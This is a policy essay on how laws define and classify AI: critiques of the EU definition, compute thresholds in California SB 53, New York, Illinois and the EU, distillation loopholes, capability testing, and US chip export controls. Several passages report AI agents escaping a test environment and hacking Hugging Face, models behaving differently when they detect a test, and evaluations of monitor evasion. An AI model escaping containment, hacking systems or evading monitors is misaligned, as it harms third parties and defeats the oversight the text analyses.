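- It must not be over-inclusive, covering cases that the law's objective gives no reason to regulate.
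- It must not be under-inclusive, missing cases that the law should cover.
- It must be precise enough to settle whether a particular case falls under it.
- It must be understandable, at least in principle, to people without expert knowledge.
- It should be practicable, so that officials can apply it with little effort and the information they usually have.
- It should be flexible enough to survive technical progress.

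The EU's enacted definition of an AI system is a good one to try them on because many other texts share its wording. It opens with "a machine-based system". "Machine-based" is easy to apply, but "system" is less precise than it looks, as the weather app shows.

The phrase "varying levels of autonomy" is easy to satisfy. Weitzel thinks that the video game Minecraft would qualify, and that Microsoft Word would too, because it often corrects phrases he didn't want changed. The optional phrase about adaptiveness makes the definition somewhat less understandable, because readers of a statute reasonably expect each phrase to have an effect. "Explicit or implicit objectives" is flexible, which helps with models whose developers never wrote down a complete list of aims. But it is not very practicable, since an official would struggle to find an implicit objective in a company's files.

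The dispute over "infers" is more serious. Weitzel finds it hard to think of a computer application outside the definition. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) reads the definition together with the Act's recitals (the explanatory passages before the main text), which exclude systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons". It concludes that the Act does not cover traditional rule-based software, even if it is complex and used for risky purposes, with a possible exception for expert systems that draw elaborate conclusions from a large store of knowledge. It also cites another scholar who thinks the Act should cover complex rule-based systems because they can be just as opaque as other AI. The clause therefore fails on precision, and it may also be over-inclusive or under-inclusive, depending on who is right.

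The list of outputs ("predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions") does little to separate dangerous systems from harmless ones. Weitzel points out that a parole system that only predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend is more dangerous than Netflix, which recommends films. He also thinks every working machine meets the requirement that outputs "can influence physical or virtual environments".

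So the definition is flexible but imprecise. Over-inclusiveness is harder to judge because Schuett measures it against the law's objective. Judging it requires knowing which duties depend on the definition. Covering Microsoft Word does fairly little harm within the AI Act, but the same definition would be far too broad in a law that required a licence for every AI system.

### Replacing "AI" with the source of the risk

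Schuett doubts that any definition of AI could meet all six requirements, because the term covers systems with such different risks. Courts already interpret many vague words in statutes, but he argues that "AI" is much vaguer than most and that judges asked to define it would face the same problem.

He thinks legislators should drop the term "AI" and name whatever causes the risk. This could be a technique, such as reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards and may find unintended ways to get them. It could also be an application, such as facial recognition, or a capability, such as moving physical objects or making decisions without human involvement. He thinks all of these are more precise than "AI" but concedes that each has a weakness.

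Classifying AI systems by technique can be over-inclusive, because a program that learns to play a game by reinforcement learning needs no regulation. It can also be under-inclusive, because few risks come from only one technique, and nobody knows whether developers will keep using today's techniques. Classifying by capability has a similar problem. An industrial robot and a vending machine can both move objects, but only the robot is likely to seriously injure someone.

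Schuett rates applications highest, although new ones will keep appearing. Schuett also calls them under-inclusive because systems with the same application can pose different risks. That sounds more like a reason to call them over-inclusive, since a law that names an application will also cover the safer systems used for it.

He proposes combining the categories. One of his examples is a regulation that applies to facial recognition for law enforcement "based on supervised learning", meaning training on labelled examples. This reduces over-inclusiveness, but every added condition also gives vendors another way to avoid the regulation. A vendor could train its software by another method and sell the police a product that does the same thing. Combining categories seems safest when each condition depends on something that would be expensive to change, which is usually truer of the application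 than of the technique.

The Commission's 2021 proposal combined a list of techniques with a list of high-risk applications. *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* (2021) objected that the list of techniques classified almost all software as AI because it included logic- and knowledge-based approaches. Schuett was more favourable because he thought the term "AI" was an "empty shell" in the proposal and the two lists determined what it covered. Legislators later removed the list of techniques, so the final Act relies even more on the list of high-risk applications.

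### What surveys of definitions can show

Weitzel collected 100 policies from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies. He found them through news reports, tracking services, law firms' alerts, think tanks and searches by country, and does not claim the list is comprehensive. He sorted the words of each definition into themes by hand. Of the definitions, 54 mention autonomy or decision-making, 46 mention learning or adaptation, and 36 mention some resemblance to humans. He estimates that a quarter of the jurisdictions use definitions that would cover a cheap calculator. Thirty-two of the policies do not define AI at all.

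*How VADER is your AI?* (Bezerra, Brownlee and colleagues, 2024) grades seven definitions of AI against seven premises, which include using unambiguous and objective terms, covering every AI technique, and excluding both ordinary software and work from other fields. It tests their scope with examples such as thermostats and a steam engine's speed governor. None of the definitions earned the grade "appropriate for regulation". Both OECD versions and the definitions in two American texts and a British bill got the worst grade, "critical risk". A Brazilian bill got a milder grade because it needed only to be revised to include generative AI and techniques for problem solving and search. The paper assesses the EU's 2021 draft, not the enacted Act, and grades it inconsistently. The discussion gives it the worst grade, while the summary table gives it the milder one.

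These results are decent evidence that broad wording is common, but much weaker evidence that the laws work badly. Many of the thirty-two policies without a definition are declarations, such as those from the Bletchley and Seoul AI summits, which impose no duties that a definition could limit. Weitzel also counts a binding Chinese regulation on generative AI among the thirty-two, but he quotes its scope clause, which limits it to services that generate text, images and other content for the public in mainland China. A company could probably tell from that clause whether the regulation applied to it. The sample was meant to contain only enacted or adopted policies, but it includes bills, among them a Canadian one that never became law.

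The hundred policies were also not all drafted independently. Sun and colleagues found that most definitions in regulations and standards derive from the OECD's, so a single awkward phrase can be counted many times.

A different problem with the VADER study is that it grades definitions by how well they pick out AI, when a definition can describe AI poorly and still suit its law. The US Algorithmic Accountability Act gets the worst grade partly because it covers ordinary data processing, but B Cavello argued that the bill should cover a spreadsheet if someone uses one to make a consequential decision. The study's usual remedy is a list of techniques found only in AI, which is hard to reconcile with its own premise that definitions should not mention technology that may become obsolete.

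Both studies examine legal texts. To find out how the laws work in practice, researchers would have to look at which companies regulators pursued, how many firms paid lawyers only to learn that they were exempt, and whether harmful products escaped regulation.

Weitzel concludes that drafters should choose the kind of error they can best tolerate. He would define autonomous weapons broadly, because a developer who engineered around a narrow definition could do terrible damage. He would make a telemarketing law narrow, because a few extra nuisance calls matter less than imposing compliance costs on every maker of a mobile app.

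### New York City's task force

A broad definition can cause problems even for a body that only studies a subject, and New York City is the standard example. A 2018 law created a task force to recommend how the city should handle automated decision systems in its agencies. The law defined these as computerised algorithms "used to make or assist in making decisions". City officials worried that this would cover everyday tools such as spreadsheets, and task force members spent a good part of their time arguing over what should count.

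Meanwhile, the task force had no list of the systems agencies were using. Two members, Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas, complained to the City Council in April 2019 that the city had not given them this information. The task force published its report that November, with general recommendations but no inventory of systems.

The definition was only part of the problem, since an agency that does not want to disclose its software can find other reasons. But it made delay easy, because the systems could not be listed until everyone agreed on what counted as one. The members might have got further by starting with a few clear cases, such as the algorithm that assigns pupils to high schools, and leaving borderline ones such as spreadsheets for later. In 2022 the city passed a law that requires agencies to report the algorithmic tools they use that materially affect the public's rights, benefits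 or safety. It excludes basic tools such as calculators, spellcheckers and spreadsheets.

### Leaving AI out of the law

Some legislators can avoid all this by writing a technology-neutral law, which regulates conduct or its results without mentioning the technology behind them. A law against fraud applies to a cloned voice as well as to a forged letter. Courts can apply negligence law to many injuries without deciding whether a piece of software is AI. Casey and Lemley, two legal scholars whom Schuett quotes, think we need rules about unsafe driving and don't need to decide whether a car with some autonomous features is a robot. A technology-neutral law does not go out of date when engineers change their methods, and a company cannot avoid it by relabelling a product.

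New Zealand's government has tried a milder version in its *Algorithm Charter*. The charter does not define "algorithm" in technical terms, and it asks the agencies that sign it to focus on algorithms with a high risk of unintended consequences. That may be good enough for a voluntary charter among public bodies, but fining companies on that basis would be unfair because they could not tell beforehand whether they were covered.

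Neutral laws can also fail when a technology makes familiar conduct much easier. Few people worry about a police officer recognising a face in a crowd, but software that identifies every passer-by gives the police a new power. A rule about looking at people in public would treat the two alike. San Francisco and Boston restricted facial recognition by name, which requires defining facial recognition but not AI.

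Another difficulty is that many rules about conduct depend on what a person knew or intended. If Orrin misleads a hotel while making a booking, perhaps neither the customer nor anyone at Pellworth intended it.

A law that regulates only harmful conduct fails most clearly in safety testing, because it gives neither Pellworth nor the developer of the original model a duty to look for dangerous abilities before release. If legislators want this testing done, they have to say which models need it, in terms that a developer can apply before the model has done anything.

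## Classifying models for safety testing

Legislators in California, New York, Illinois and the EU have all chosen training compute to classify models for safety testing. If a model took more than a set number of operations to train, its developer has to look for dangerous abilities, or at least publish how it looks for them. Training compute is a proxy for those abilities, and much of its appeal is that a developer can know it very early.

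### A category that applies before any harm

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, is concerned with single incidents in which a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The model might give expert-level help with a biological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user.

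A safety regulator has to act before a harm of this size occurs, partly because nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it. Some of the danger arises even before release, when a developer uses a new model internally. SB 53 therefore requires large developers to assess the risks of internal use as well, and to send summaries of those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

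Lawmakers who act early have little evidence about what goes wrong. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, calls this an "evidence dilemma" because premature rules may entrench bad policies, while delay may leave people exposed. SB 53 addresses the dilemma by requiring fairly little, mainly published safety plans and incident reports, which can inform later laws. John Bailey, in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), thinks mandatory transparency is the right place to start when the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Light requirements also make a crude category easier to tolerate, because a developer covered by mistake has to write some documents but doesn't have to shelve a product.

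SB 53 also lists criteria for California to use in any future definition. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, developers should ideally be able to tell before training whether the law covers them, the answer should be simple to work out, and outsiders should be able to check it. Training compute does well on the first two criteria. A developer has to arrange chips and electricity long before a large training run, so it knows roughly how many operations to expect. Outsiders have a harder time checking the figure because they usually have to estimate it from chips, data centres and whatever the developer has published.

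Compute has also been a reasonably good indicator of ability, since larger models trained on more text usually do better at most tasks. Because computation is expensive, a high compute threshold excludes universities and small firms without naming them. An analysis for the California Assembly describes SB 53 as aimed at developers who use "an extraordinarily high amount of compute power".

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, partly because he thought that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which sets its threshold at the same number of operations. The legislature acknowledged his concern in the new law's findings, writing that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need further legislation.

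### Estimating a model's training compute

For most language models, two figures are enough for a decent estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. The computer first multiplies each parameter by a value and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations. It then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about four more.

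Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is therefore 6 × (4.05×10^11) × (1.56×10^13), or about 3.8×10^25 operations. This is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 but below the American states' threshold of 10^26, so the EU presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, while California doesn't count it as a frontier model.

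Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, so N in the formula should count only the parameters in use. The formula also leaves out much of the computation in reinforcement learning, where a model writes many attempts at a problem and the developer trains it on the results. Writing an attempt takes about two operations per parameter for each token, even if the developer then discards the attempt.

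Whether to count those operations is a legal question, and the laws word it differently. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A recital to the EU AI Act also mentions synthetic data generation, the use of a model to write training text. Two people counting carefully could therefore calculate different totals for the same model, which matters if it is near a threshold.

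### The American and European lines

SB 53 uses a series of definitions to specify which models and developers it covers. The first, "artificial intelligence model", is oddly defined in nearly the words the OECD uses for an AI system. That would cause problems in a law that relied on the term, but SB 53 narrows its scope with later definitions. A "foundation model" is an AI model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

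Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only large frontier developers must also write and follow a public safety framework and publish summaries of their risk assessments. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could train one of the world's most powerful models and have only the first set of duties.

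New York's RAISE Act originally differed more from California's SB 53. According to *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 Center for Data Innovation article by Michelle Lopes Maldonado, the act combined a similar threshold with a minimum of $100 million in computing costs, and it also covered models distilled from larger ones. Amendments in March 2026 removed the cost minimum and the distillation provision in favour of California's language. Illinois's SB 315 uses the same definition. The states still impose different obligations on large developers. For example, New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

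The EU AI Act has a broader base category, general-purpose models. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest treating a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Providers of these models must supply documentation and have a copyright policy, with some exemptions for open-source models. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes the model has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses a systemic risk. Its provider must then test the model (including with adversarial tests), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

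| Law | Model line | Who has the heavier duties | What else can change a model's status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Nothing in the definition |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | As in California | As in California | The 2026 amendments removed the cost minimum and the rule on distilled models |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California | Follows California's definition |
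| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations | Providers of models with systemic risk, whatever their revenue | The provider can rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the line |

The last column shows a bigger difference than the tenfold gap between the thresholds. In the EU, a provider can argue that its model is weaker than the most advanced ones despite the computation used to train it. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation on other grounds, such as its abilities or its number of business users. California's threshold is easier to apply because it allows neither adjustment, but the state must accept any misclassifications that result.

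### Proposals in Congress

A House discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would put California's definition into federal law. Three other proposals would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The policy newsletter Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None had become law by early December.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, targets frontier models and provides for evaluations, but Trahan's revised version sets no binding federal safety standards. Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, developers would need the government's approval to release advanced models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, targets the company as well as the model. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable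 when their models' unintended actions harm third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

These differences affect how accurate the category has to be. A rough category is tolerable when it only determines who publishes a safety plan. If it determines who needs permission to release a product, misclassification may delay a harmless model by months or allow a dangerous one to be released without review. A limit on the growth of capabilities requires a measure of capabilities, because a developer can make a model much better without using more computation.

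Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026, would let the government block a model based on the harm it is expected to cause. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the government would have to convince a federal court of a foreseeable and imminent risk from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. The harm would have to exceed the same thresholds California uses, 50 people or $1 billion. This test is close to the law's real concern, but it sets a high burden of proof for something that hasn't happened yet. Critics said it would make dangerous models harder to stop. Anthropic promised to rewrite a different part of the bill, which determines which state laws it would override.

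At the end of November, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed compute threshold of 10^25 operations after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, appealed for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he put the leading models at about 10^27, a hundred times higher, and argued that compliance costs would be harder for smaller firms and independent developers to bear than for big laboratories.

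Training a model with 10^25 operations costs about $14 million. An Nvidia H100 chip performs perhaps 4×10^14 useful operations per second in a large training run, so the run would take about seven million chip-hours, at two dollars each. Few independent developers spend that much on one model. They could still exceed the threshold if the law counted other people's training, because anyone who spends a hundred dollars adapting Llama 3.1 405B ends up with a model that took 3.8×10^25 operations to train. For small developers, the wording on whose operations count probably matters more than the threshold itself.

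Sacks's gap of a hundred also looks too large for some leading models, given what Anthropic disclosed a few days later.

### How well compute tracks danger

Critics of compute thresholds used to worry mostly that they would cover too many models. When President Biden's 2023 executive order introduced the threshold of 10^26 operations, no model on the market had reached it. According to the Center for Data Innovation, xAI's Grok 3 was the first to pass it, in February 2025, and the research group Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Maldonado concludes that a threshold meant for a handful of systems will cover a couple of hundred.

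Covering two hundred models would be over-inclusive if the laws are meant for the few most advanced ones. But if the aim is to prevent mass casualties, every model that could help someone make a weapon needs testing, even if better models exist. The laws don't make their aim entirely clear. SB 53 has findings about both tracking the frontier and catastrophic risk, and the EU defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. A comparative definition keeps the list short, but it could release a model from testing because a competitor had built a stronger one, even though the first model would be no safer than before.

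*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December 2026, gives evidence for the opposite worry. Jared Kaplan, who as Anthropic's chief science officer is in a position to know, wrote that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations. Outside estimates, he wrote, had typically been too high. If the same is true of other companies, Epoch's projected counts are also probably too high, and outsiders can check compute less reliably than is desirable under California's criteria.

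The statement covers "most" models without naming them. A forum post, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the figure includes training after pretraining, so it doesn't leave out a large amount of reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replies there that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's strongest families, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26. It is plausible that they did, but this is a guess.

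Even so, the effect on SB 53 is considerable. Once Anthropic has trained one model with more than 10^26 operations, it is a frontier developer, and its revenue makes it a large one. But the duties to publish a transparency report and to report incidents apply to new frontier models, so a Claude model below that threshold is outside both, however capable it is. Anthropic publishes long safety reports on its models anyway, but SB 53 does little to ensure that companies do so for models below the threshold.

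Distillation makes this kind of gap easier to create. A developer trains a small "student" model on the answers of a large "teacher", and the student picks up much of the teacher's ability. Suppose the student has 30 billion parameters and trains on 10 trillion tokens. By the formula, that takes 1.8×10^24 operations, well below every threshold for heavier duties, even if training the teacher took 10^27. California counts modifications to "a preceding foundation model", but a student is usually a separate model, so the teacher's training doesn't obviously count. Under the EU's recital on synthetic data, the compute used to generate the teacher's answers might count, but that is much less than the compute used to train the teacher. New York's original rule on distilled models dealt with this directly, and it is a pity that the legislature dropped it to match California.

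Better training methods have the same effect without a teacher model. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, using about 37 billion parameters for each one, which works out at 3.3×10^24 operations. The reasoning model it built on V3 rivalled OpenAI's best released reasoning model in January 2025. That model would have been below even the EU's threshold by a factor of about three, unless the later training was far larger than DeepSeek reported.

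A model's capabilities also depend on how much computation a user gives it after training. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute let AI agents spend different numbers of tokens on the same tasks. About 8% of the institute's narrow cybersecurity problems went unsolved until agents could use at least 10 million tokens. Models completed a simulated network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, only when they could use at least 30 million tokens.

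The researchers also estimated the longest task a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For the best models, this rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 when the token budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million. On a set of healthcare questions, however, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. Extra computation seems to help most on tasks where an agent can check its own work, and hacking is one of them. A training-compute threshold classifies a model the same way whether its user spends one dollar on a problem or ten thousand.

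These laws can also fail because of how they define a reportable incident, no matter where they set the compute line. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state considered the incident below SB 53's reporting threshold. The law's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

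### Testing for dangerous abilities

An alternative is to classify a model by what it can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes one way to measure this for biological weapons. Novices simulate the core steps of an attack, some with access to the model and some without, and testers compare how often each group succeeds. Many developers already have safety frameworks that name abilities they consider intolerable without sufficient safeguards. A law could also name such abilities, and it would then cover distilled or efficiently trained models as readily as huge ones.

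A law can't use test results to decide who has to test, because somebody has to run the test first. It needs another category for that, based on something easier to measure, such as compute. The results also come after training, when the developer has already spent the money and may be using the model internally.

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, warned in a call for research proposals that capability evaluations were not on course to be good enough for the role people expected them to play. AISI's findings show one reason, which is that a model's score depends on the computation budget used in the test. A developer that wanted to stay below a capability line could test with a small budget and truthfully report the score. To prevent this, the law would have to set the budget, but a sensible budget one year might be too small the next, because newer models gain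 more from extra computation and tokens get cheaper. AISI suggests reporting scores at a range of budgets, which is better science but makes it harder to decide whether a model crosses the line.

A statute could partly fix this by requiring testers to keep raising the budget until the score stops improving or the cost reaches a stated limit. But no choice of budget would solve the known problem of models that behave differently when they detect a test.

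### Regulating the company

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), argue that regulation should start from the developer. Duties would begin when a company's annual spending on AI research and development passed a high threshold, perhaps $1 billion. Many of a safety regulator's concerns are about a company and not any one model, such as how the company guards its research secrets, how it uses unreleased models, and whether employees can safely report a problem. A company-based law would also have covered all of Anthropic's 2026 models without anyone counting operations. And a developer can't easily cut its research budget to avoid the law and still keep up with its competitors.

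Spending on AI research seems a better measure than revenue for this purpose. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by the spring of 2025 without selling anything. A revenue test would group it with very small businesses. Outsiders can also audit accounts more easily than training runs, though a company would have some freedom in deciding what counts as AI research.

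The main objection to the company test is that a small firm could distil a dangerous model, or make one by training an open-weight model further in biology. The test misses both cases, and this problem grows as training gets cheaper. The test may also cover a large company that spends most of its research budget on harmless products, but that is a smaller problem because such a company can afford the paperwork.

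California may end up covering far more companies. The state's November 2026 recommendations call for baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow", along with independent testing and emergency shutdown powers (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If the legislature takes "all" literally, the law will cover small firms, and the state will have to decide which standards make sense for a company that only adapts other people's models.

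### Pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested another measure, pretraining loss. This is how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant. Pachocki proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they had become good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. He intended companies to pace themselves this way, but legislators could adopt similar limits.

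The best feature of loss is that it measures how well a model predicts text. Two models with the same loss on the same text predict it equally well, even if one took ten times as much computation to train. Loss would therefore reflect efficiency gains that a compute threshold misses. Researchers can also forecast it fairly well before a training run.

Kaplan's reply gives good reasons not to use loss alone. He compared loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that this index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, accounting for each benchmark's difficulty. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had a loss of about 0.902 to 0.904 but scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit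 between 0.88 and 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through.

Most of that difference came from reinforcement learning, which loss is designed to leave out. Kaplan also worries that a limit on loss would push developers towards smaller pretrained models with heavier training afterwards, which may be less safe. A more basic problem for legislators is that each laboratory measures loss on its own text and in its own units, so a limit written into a statute would be meaningless until a regulator chose a common test text and kept developers from training on it.

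### Combining the measures

Kaplan suggests combining a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would also place outside auditors inside the laboratories to check the figures. This covers more of what people fear than any single number, but it is a plan for a few companies with large research staffs, and a firm that wants to know whether a law applies to it needs something simpler.

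The reach of a combined definition depends heavily on whether it joins its conditions with "and" or "or". California's heavier duties apply only when a model exceeds 10^26 operations and its developer has over $500 million in revenue, so a developer avoids them by falling short of either threshold. In the EU, a model can enter the systemic-risk class by passing the compute threshold or by the Commission's decision. "Or" is safer when the harm could be catastrophic and the first duty is easy to meet.

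On the evidence so far, a reasonable law would require basic information from any developer that exceeds either a compute threshold or a spending threshold, with a separate rule for models distilled from covered ones. Capability tests could then determine which models need stronger safeguards. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made a similar case in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), treating compute as a first filter for deciding which models regulators should examine more closely. Nobody examines the models that a filter misses, so Anthropic's disclosure is a problem for a filter based on compute alone. Adding a spending threshold would close much of that gap. Dangerous models from small firms would remain a problem, but the Commission's power to designate individual models seems more useful there than another numerical threshold.

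### The model underneath Orrin

Pellworth started from an open-weight model trained with 8×10^25 operations and used another 2.5×10^25 to train it further. SB 53 counts both, for a total of 1.05×10^26. Assuming the resulting model is still general enough to be a foundation model, it is now a frontier model under California law.

On the most natural reading of California's law, the model is a frontier model, but neither Pellworth nor the company that made the original model is a frontier developer. To be one, a developer must have trained a frontier model, and the computing power "the person has used, or intends to use" on it must exceed 10^26 operations. Pellworth used only a quarter of that amount. The original company used more than Pellworth but still less than 10^26, and it never trained a frontier model.

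A lawyer could argue instead that Pellworth should count the whole 1.05×10^26, because the definition of a frontier developer refers to the "technical specifications" for a frontier model, and these include the rule that adds the two runs together. But the words "the person has used" are hard to reconcile with that reading, and the legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. If a court accepted the argument, Pellworth would have to publish transparency reports and report critical incidents, but with $40 million in revenue, it would not have the duties of a large developer.

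If the original company had done the further training itself, it would have used 1.05×10^26 operations in total and would be a frontier developer, even if the resulting parameters were identical. This seems to give companies a reason to split a training run between them. Even two subsidiaries of the same group might try it, because SB 53 explicitly includes affiliates when it counts revenue but not when it counts operations. A judge who read the definition in light of its purpose would probably reject the tactic, but the legislature could settle the question with a short amendment. New York and Illinois have adopted California's definition, so their laws presumably have the same gap.

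In the EU, the original model's training compute is eight times the threshold, so the AI Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk and its developer has the heavier duties. Publishing the weights doesn't remove these duties, because the exemptions for open-source models don't cover models with systemic risk. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if its further training uses more than a third of the original compute. Pellworth used 2.5×10^25, or 31% of the original 8×10^25, which is just below the limit of about 2.67×10^25. If it had used about 7% more compute, it would have become the provider of a model with systemic risk.

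The one-third rule is easy to calculate, but it gives odd results because it measures the compute used for a modification relative to the compute used to train the original model. If Pellworth had applied the same further training to Llama 3.1 405B, it would have used about two thirds of the original compute and become a provider, even though that model was trained with less than half as much compute as the one Pellworth actually modified. The rule also misses one of the modifications that should worry a safety regulator most. Researchers have removed the safety training from open-weight models for a few hundred dollars, using far less than a third of the original compute.

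Pellworth is still the provider of an AI system in the EU, and its duties in that role depend on how Orrin is used. But the three American laws don't require anyone to test the model that Orrin runs on. In the EU, the duty to test for systemic risk falls on the original developer, who may never have seen Pellworth's version.

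## Classifying AI for export control

Safety testers usually have to assume that anyone might end up using a model. Export officials can be more selective because they decide both which items to restrict and who can receive them. For example, an AI chip that can be shipped to a hospital in Oslo without a licence may need one to be shipped to a Chinese company's office across the street, and the licence may be refused.

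### Item, destination, user and use

Export controls, as Cremean (2026) describes them, restrict the movement of goods, services, technology, information and money across borders. In the US, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the main system for commercial items that also have military uses. An exporter first looks for the item on BIS's control list, where each entry has a code. Data-centre AI chips, for example, are in entry 3A090. Items not on the list are classed as EAR99, and most of those can be exported without a licence.

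The exporter then looks up the destination, since an entry may require a licence only for some countries. Next it checks the recipient against lists of restricted companies and, for advanced chips, finds out where the recipient's ultimate parent has its headquarters. Finally it considers what the recipient will do with the item, because even an ordinary laptop can need a licence if the exporter knows it is for a missile programme.

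A broad entry on the control list does less harm than a broad definition in a safety law, because the item is only one of four tests and most shipments pass the other three. Those three tests also make the system harder to apply, because an exporter can measure its own product but has to rely on customers for much of the other information it needs.

### Measuring a chip

BIS has concentrated on chips, which are easier than software to count, inspect and stop at a border. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced the two measures it still uses, total processing performance (TPP) and performance density:

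TPP = TOPS × bit length

Performance density = TPP ÷ die area

TOPS is how many trillion operations a chip can perform per second, counting a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip works on. A chip can typically perform twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so multiplying TOPS by bit length gives about the same score for both. If the scores differ, the highest one counts. Die area is the size of the chip's silicon in square millimetres.

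A chip designed or marketed for data centres falls under entry 3A090 if it meets the conditions in any row of this table.

| Part of the entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Its die measures 814 square millimetres, which gives a performance density of about 19.4. The chip's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold, so its density does not affect its classification.

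Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers after BIS published these limits, presumably to fall just below them. The chip performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second on a die of the same size, which gives it a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. Its TPP is 32 points below the minimum in the third row, and its density is slightly below the minimum in the fourth.

The density test is meant to prevent a different kind of evasion. Without it, a designer could replace one powerful chip with several small ones, each under 4,800, and leave the buyer to wire them together.

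Whether a chip needs a licence also depends on how it is marketed. BIS exempts chips with a TPP below 4,800 if they are neither designed nor marketed for data centres. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, has a TPP of about 5,300, so the company made a slower version for China, the 4090D, with a TPP of about 4,700. The 4090D is dense enough to meet the criteria in the second row, so it would need a licence if Nvidia sold it for data centres.

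Neither measure accounts for memory. The H20 moves data between its memory and its processor faster than the H100 does, which often limits how quickly a chip can run a trained model. The H20 is therefore rather good for answering users, though poor for training. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that it would need a licence for the H20 anyway, but that summer the government agreed to let sales resume.

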